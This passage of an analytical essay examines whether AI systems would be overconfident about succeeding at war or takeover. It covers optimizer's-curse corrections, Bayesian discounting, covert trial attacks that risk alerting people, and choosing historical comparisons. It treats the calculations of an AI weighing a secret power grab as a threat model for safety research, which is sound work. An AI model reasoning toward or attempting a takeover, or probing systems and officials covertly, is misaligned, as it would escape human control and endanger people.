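The facts may be harder for the system to obtain than for people, especially when obtaining them requires good vision or spatial judgment. The system may also need more examples than people do to notice that a group of cases is unlike the rest. FS gives the hypothetical example of an animated heat map in which people quickly spot an interesting area that the AI can't see, even though the AI drew the map. Finally, the system may never have calibrated itself on a question that seemed unimportant until the world changed and many decisions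 came to depend on it.

War and coercion could fall under any of these. Facts about an enemy's resolve are hard for anyone to learn, but a government knows its own intentions better than an outside system does. Recognizing that a particular government is unlike the others may depend on a few odd details. A system that had only written software would have had little reason to test its beliefs about surrender.

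FS thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of dangerous projects would need far more data than people to learn the same thing. His examples included major biological engineering and building a more capable successor. Buck, another participant, thought that systems strong enough to take over could probably handle their own overconfidence, but that earlier, weaker systems might still make the situation worse.

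JG accepted that there could be fields where an early dangerous system would predict less well than people. He found poor predictions where data are scarce more plausible than overconfidence everywhere, and said he had not been disputing that a system might be overconfident only in fields with little feedback. He and McCluskey therefore disagree little, since McCluskey's worry was always about such fields.

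Poor predictions aren't necessarily overconfident, so JG could accept all this and still reject McCluskey's conclusion. But if predictions about war are poor, and enough systems or plans are independent, selection can make the attackers overconfident. In the worked example, errors were scattered, with no general overconfidence beyond the 3 points that come from measuring errors in log-odds, and the attackers still overrated themselves by 48 points.

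### How large a discount?

A system that understood the optimizer's curse could allow for it. Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as uncertain evidence and moving it towards what similar cases suggest. If true log-odds are normally distributed among comparable attempts, with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, and the system's error has standard deviation *s*, the corrected log-odds are

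w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

and *x* is the system's original estimate in log-odds.

Suppose the typical comparable attempt has a 10% chance, and *t* and *s* are both 1. Then *w* is one half, and an original estimate of 50% falls to about 25%. The original estimate must be 90% for the corrected one to reach 50%. A system whose true chance is 10% will make an error that large only once in about 180,000 tries. The chance that at least one of 500 such systems attacks drops to 0.3%, just as it did when the errors were half as large.

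The correction depends on *s*, which a system doesn't know in a new field. Suppose it has measured an error of 1 on familiar tasks, but its error about wars is 2. If it applies the discount that suits familiar tasks, its chance of attacking is 1.4% again, and the chance that at least one of 500 systems attacks returns to 99.9%, so the larger error cancels the whole benefit of the correction. With the right discount for an error of 2, the system would attack only if its original estimate exceeded 99.98%.

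JG's simpler method of lowering every estimate has the same problem. A system that is well calibrated on familiar tasks would learn from its record not to lower its estimates. One that had been 10 points overconfident would cut an 80% estimate to 70% and still attack, even if its true chance of success in the new field were 30%.

A more careful system could allow for not knowing the size of its error. Suppose it thinks its error in a new field is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and it estimates a 90% chance of success where comparable attempts have a 10% chance. An estimate this far from 10% is much more likely if the error is large. By Bayes' rule, the system should now be about 92% sure that its error is 2, and its corrected chance of success is roughly a quarter, compared with 50% if it had known the error was 1.

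This is the best version of the argument that a capable agent would correct itself, because the agent doesn't need experience of war. It only has to treat an unexpectedly good chance of conquering the world as a sign that it has made a mistake. But it must have reasonable beliefs about how large its errors might be and which attempts are comparable. If it thinks an error of 2 is almost impossible, or that its situation is unlike any earlier one, it won't lower its estimate enough.

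A system that discounts its estimates too heavily may also pass up a real opportunity. That mistake would help people threatened by a hostile AI, but it could hurt them if a friendly system rejected a good medical treatment or safety plan because it had learned to distrust all its estimates.

### Small trials, comparisons and waiting

Gathering more evidence would help more than blindly lowering the estimate. For example, a system that considers a 10% and a 90% chance of success equally likely would forecast 50%. One trial with the same odds as the real attempt would move that forecast to 82% after a success or 18% after a failure. If the trial had only a 30% chance of resembling the real attempt, and its result was otherwise a coin toss, a success would raise the forecast only to about 60%.

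Trials of a takeover are unlikely to resemble a real attempt. A system could test whether it can break into a computer or persuade an official, but people may concede something small that they would resist if they knew its purpose. Trials could also expose the system. If each has an independent 5% chance of alerting people, ten have about a 40% chance of doing so, and alerting people would change the odds that the system was trying to measure. Even a useful result would help only if the system revised its estimate.

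Comparison cases are safer because the system can study them in private. Suppose it counts 20 historical attempts to conquer the known world, all of which eventually failed. The rule from Dawid's rain example puts the chance of success at (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 5%. These are all attacks people chose to make, and most of the attackers presumably expected to win. The failure rate therefore already includes the effect of choosing plans that look better than they are, and the system doesn't have to estimate that effect separately.

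A system that wanted to attack could still find a more encouraging comparison, such as military coups or hostile takeovers of companies, many of which succeed. It might also argue that no earlier conqueror could copy itself. If its choice of comparison is as biased as its original estimate, consulting history will only make it more confident. It could guard against this by choosing the comparison before forming an estimate, or by averaging over several comparisons and treating the disagreement between them as part of the uncertainty.

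McCluskey grants that waiting would improve an AI's calibration, but it helps only if the system uses the time to make forecasts and see how they turn out. Some of the most useful evidence could come from other AIs. If one attacks and fails, the rest learn something about the odds of success without taking the risk themselves, although people will probably strengthen their defences afterwards. But a system that believes its rivals are about to win won't wait for this evidence.

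Unlike a system secretly trying to seize power, the system in Hua's scenario can ask people to check its work. It can also test a safety method on small models and record a forecast for each test. Hua would like to train systems to think like scientists. He would also like to use forecasting as a benchmark, but he worries that there is too little training data and that good forecasters may still be badly calibrated about their own work. A commenter replied that there is plenty to forecast, such as the course of a patient's illness or whether a change to a program will make its tests fail. Developers could also require a forecast whenever a system's decision has consequences outside the conversation.

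That would provide the data, but it wouldn't guarantee that calibration would carry over to building a superintelligence. People would also have to accept the forecasts. Hua hopes that a well-calibrated system would say when it needed more time to make its successor safe, and would help arrange a slowdown. One commenter feared that a company in a hurry would retrain such a system until it agreed to go ahead, making it overconfident.
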